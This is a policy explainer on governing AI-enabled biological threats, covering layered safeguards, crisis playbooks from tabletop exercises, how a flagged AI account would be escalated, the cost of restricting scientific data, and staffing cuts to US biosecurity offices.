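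Layered safeguards need to include detection, because a safeguard that reports failed attempts is much more useful than one that only blocks them. Suppose that four independent safeguards each stop 70% of attempts. An attempt then has a 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, chance of getting past all four. Someone who could try 50 times without consequences would have a 33% chance of getting through at least once. If each failed attempt also carried a 10% chance of arrest, the chance of ever getting through would be only about 7.5%, even with unlimited attempts.

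The numbers are invented, and the calculation is valid only if the safeguards are independent. A trained scientist with a good institutional address might satisfy an AI company and a supplier for the same reason, so those two safeguards would act as one. A state that needs neither the company nor the supplier would face only the other two safeguards, and 9% of its attempts would succeed.

Several of RAND's measures would also be less effective if only the United States adopted them, and the hardest would take more than four years to build. Guerra told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. If it crosses them in less than four years, people will have to rely for a while on only the measures that are quick to introduce.

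### Playbooks from an imagined crisis

RAND's nine-part plan focuses on what to do before a release, while a playbook can also cover what comes after. Shenk and colleagues drew their playbook from the ten Viral Uplift exercises. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* describes the method as used in a related exercise. Players act as a committee of the National Security Council, diagnose the crisis and recommend a response to the president. The researchers then compile the common issues, capabilities and playbooks.

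The Viral Uplift playbooks suggest ways to handle the disputed issues using the capabilities that players asked for. In the dispute over when to retaliate, for example, a government might agree in advance not to accuse a rival of releasing a virus until intelligence officers and laboratory scientists have separately assessed whether the release was an accident. It might also agree that a named official will report their disagreements to the president. The government would still have to decide whether to retaliate, but the rule would stop it from deciding on the word of the first confident adviser.

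*ThinkTankWeekly's Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario (2026)*, a second-hand summary, reports that players thought advanced AI capabilities probably could not be contained. They prioritized medical countermeasures, threat detection and partnerships with private companies. As a result, the playbooks may cover prevention in less depth.

A playbook compiled from discussions is a draft. The organisers could test it by giving it to officials who did not help write it and seeing whether they decide faster, or at least disagree on fewer points.

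RAND and Helena, an organisation that runs projects on global problems, took a more practical approach at a workshop in Washington in January 2026. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes how 22 participants worked in small teams on different parts of the problem, such as model capabilities, weak points in supply chains and gaps in governance. They proposed measures and identified what each would depend on, how it might fail and what trade-offs it would involve. They also drew up preliminary roadmaps and said who would be responsible for what.

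In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) screened earlier proposals for likely feasibility and impact and prioritized seven strategies. They also assigned responsibility, which may have been more useful than adding to the many existing lists of safeguards. One strategy is to enforce existing protections on materials and equipment. A government could begin that without waiting for new technology if it still has the staff to do it.

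### One alert, five decisions

Suppose monitoring at an American AI company flags an account. The user has spent three weeks asking about a dangerous disease, has not named an employer, and has started asking how to rent laboratory space. A procedure for this alert would have to cover at least five decisions.

| Decision | Who decides | Where authority is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Block the account, watch it or leave it alone | The company's safety staff | How long they may watch before telling anyone |
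| Report the user, and to whom | The company's managers and lawyers | No federal law clearly requires a report, and no single agency is responsible for biosecurity |
| Open an investigation | The FBI if the user is in the United States, intelligence agencies if abroad | Who leads while the user's location is unknown |
| Warn health officials about an unproven threat | The investigating agency, perhaps with the White House | Who may share secret information with doctors who lack clearance |
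| Search for cases, prepare laboratories or alert the public | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and state health departments | Who combines the disease data that different federal departments hold |

Even if the company's staff are sure that something is wrong, they first face a difficult choice between blocking the account and continuing to watch it. Blocking stops the model from helping the user, but it also stops the company from gathering evidence and may send the user to a model that nobody monitors. If the company keeps watching, it can gather more evidence, but the user keeps learning. A procedure could let the company switch the user to a weaker model and require it to report the case within 24 hours, so that investigators rather than the company decide whether to keep watching in secret or intervene.

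Later decisions could have triggers like those Panjabi used. The FBI might tell one named officer at the CDC about the alert once it confirms that the user has access to a laboratory. The CDC might then ask nearby hospitals to look for unusual cases without explaining why, and go public only if it finds some or if investigators lose track of the user. Most alerts would end long before any public announcement.

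The procedure also has to cover cases where doctors notice an unusual cluster of illness before AI companies detect anything suspicious. Health officials may then want the companies to search their records for related conversations. Someone would have to decide how broad that search could be, and a judge might reasonably refuse one that covered every user who had asked about a fever.

Proposals from February, republished by The Republic of Agora (2026), would settle some of the unclear handovers by creating a unit for biological threat intelligence under the Director of National Intelligence and requiring the CDC to integrate disease data from across the government. The Federation of American Scientists sees a deeper problem. Its report *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the American system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain kinds of threat. Clearer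 authority would help get the alert in this example to the right person, but it would not help against a group that leaves no trace until people fall ill.

### What restrictions cost open science

RAND's plan would also protect biological data and design tools, many of which scientists now share freely. Guerra proposes tiers of access, so that only legitimate researchers could obtain the datasets most open to misuse. She accepts that this could slow lifesaving work. American policymakers treated information about nuclear weapons as "born classified", meaning secret from its creation. But biologists collect most of their data to understand and treat disease, and they progress partly by using each other's results.

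NTI's players doubted such controls because much of the data is already public, but Guerra's proposal is more practical for data that doesn't exist yet. She wants large new projects to produce data for curing diseases, and their funders can set the terms of access before anyone has a copy.

The burden on scientists depends heavily on how many people the restrictions cover. Suppose vetting takes three days of a scientist's time each year. If 20,000 scientists need vetting, they lose 60,000 working days a year, or about 270 person-years at 220 working days each. If the restricted tier contains only the most sensitive data and 1,000 people need access, they lose about 14 person-years. Delays can matter more than the time spent on forms, especially during an outbreak, so a fair system would need a fast route for emergencies and some way to appeal.

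AI companies face the same trade-off. Axios reports that in August Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, a key step in drug development. The company didn't offer protein design to general users of its most capable model, because the same research abilities could help someone develop a weapon. The Belfer Center accepts that complying with regulation often costs money, but argues that greater safety also benefits the companies and researchers who pay. This argument is more convincing for a large drug company than for a small university laboratory, which has a much smaller budget for compliance.

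### The offices that would carry out the plans

By the end of Biden's term, the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security, former officials told the Inquirer. The team shrank rapidly after President Trump returned to office in 2025. His administration removed all the staff of the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, created to lead the response to a major outbreak, and closed a health security unit at the National Security Council. It also broke up parts of the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that dealt with biological threats. Arnold and Mauroni describe similar losses among the government's specialists in countering chemical and biological weapons.

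Much of the account of the White House cuts comes from anonymous former officials, who may view their old teams favorably. A White House official told the newspaper that the administration's commitment to addressing biological risks was clear and that it had been developing policy for more than a year. The administration has since issued its new DNA screening policy, and OpenAI has briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks. The pandemic office came back in the spring as Ebola spread in Africa.

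Rebuilding an office during an outbreak is a poor substitute for keeping one, because its staff have to learn the procedure while carrying it out. Three of the former officials said at times nobody at the White House had worked solely on biosecurity. At those times, a call about the flagged account would have gone to someone with other duties, who might never have seen the playbook.
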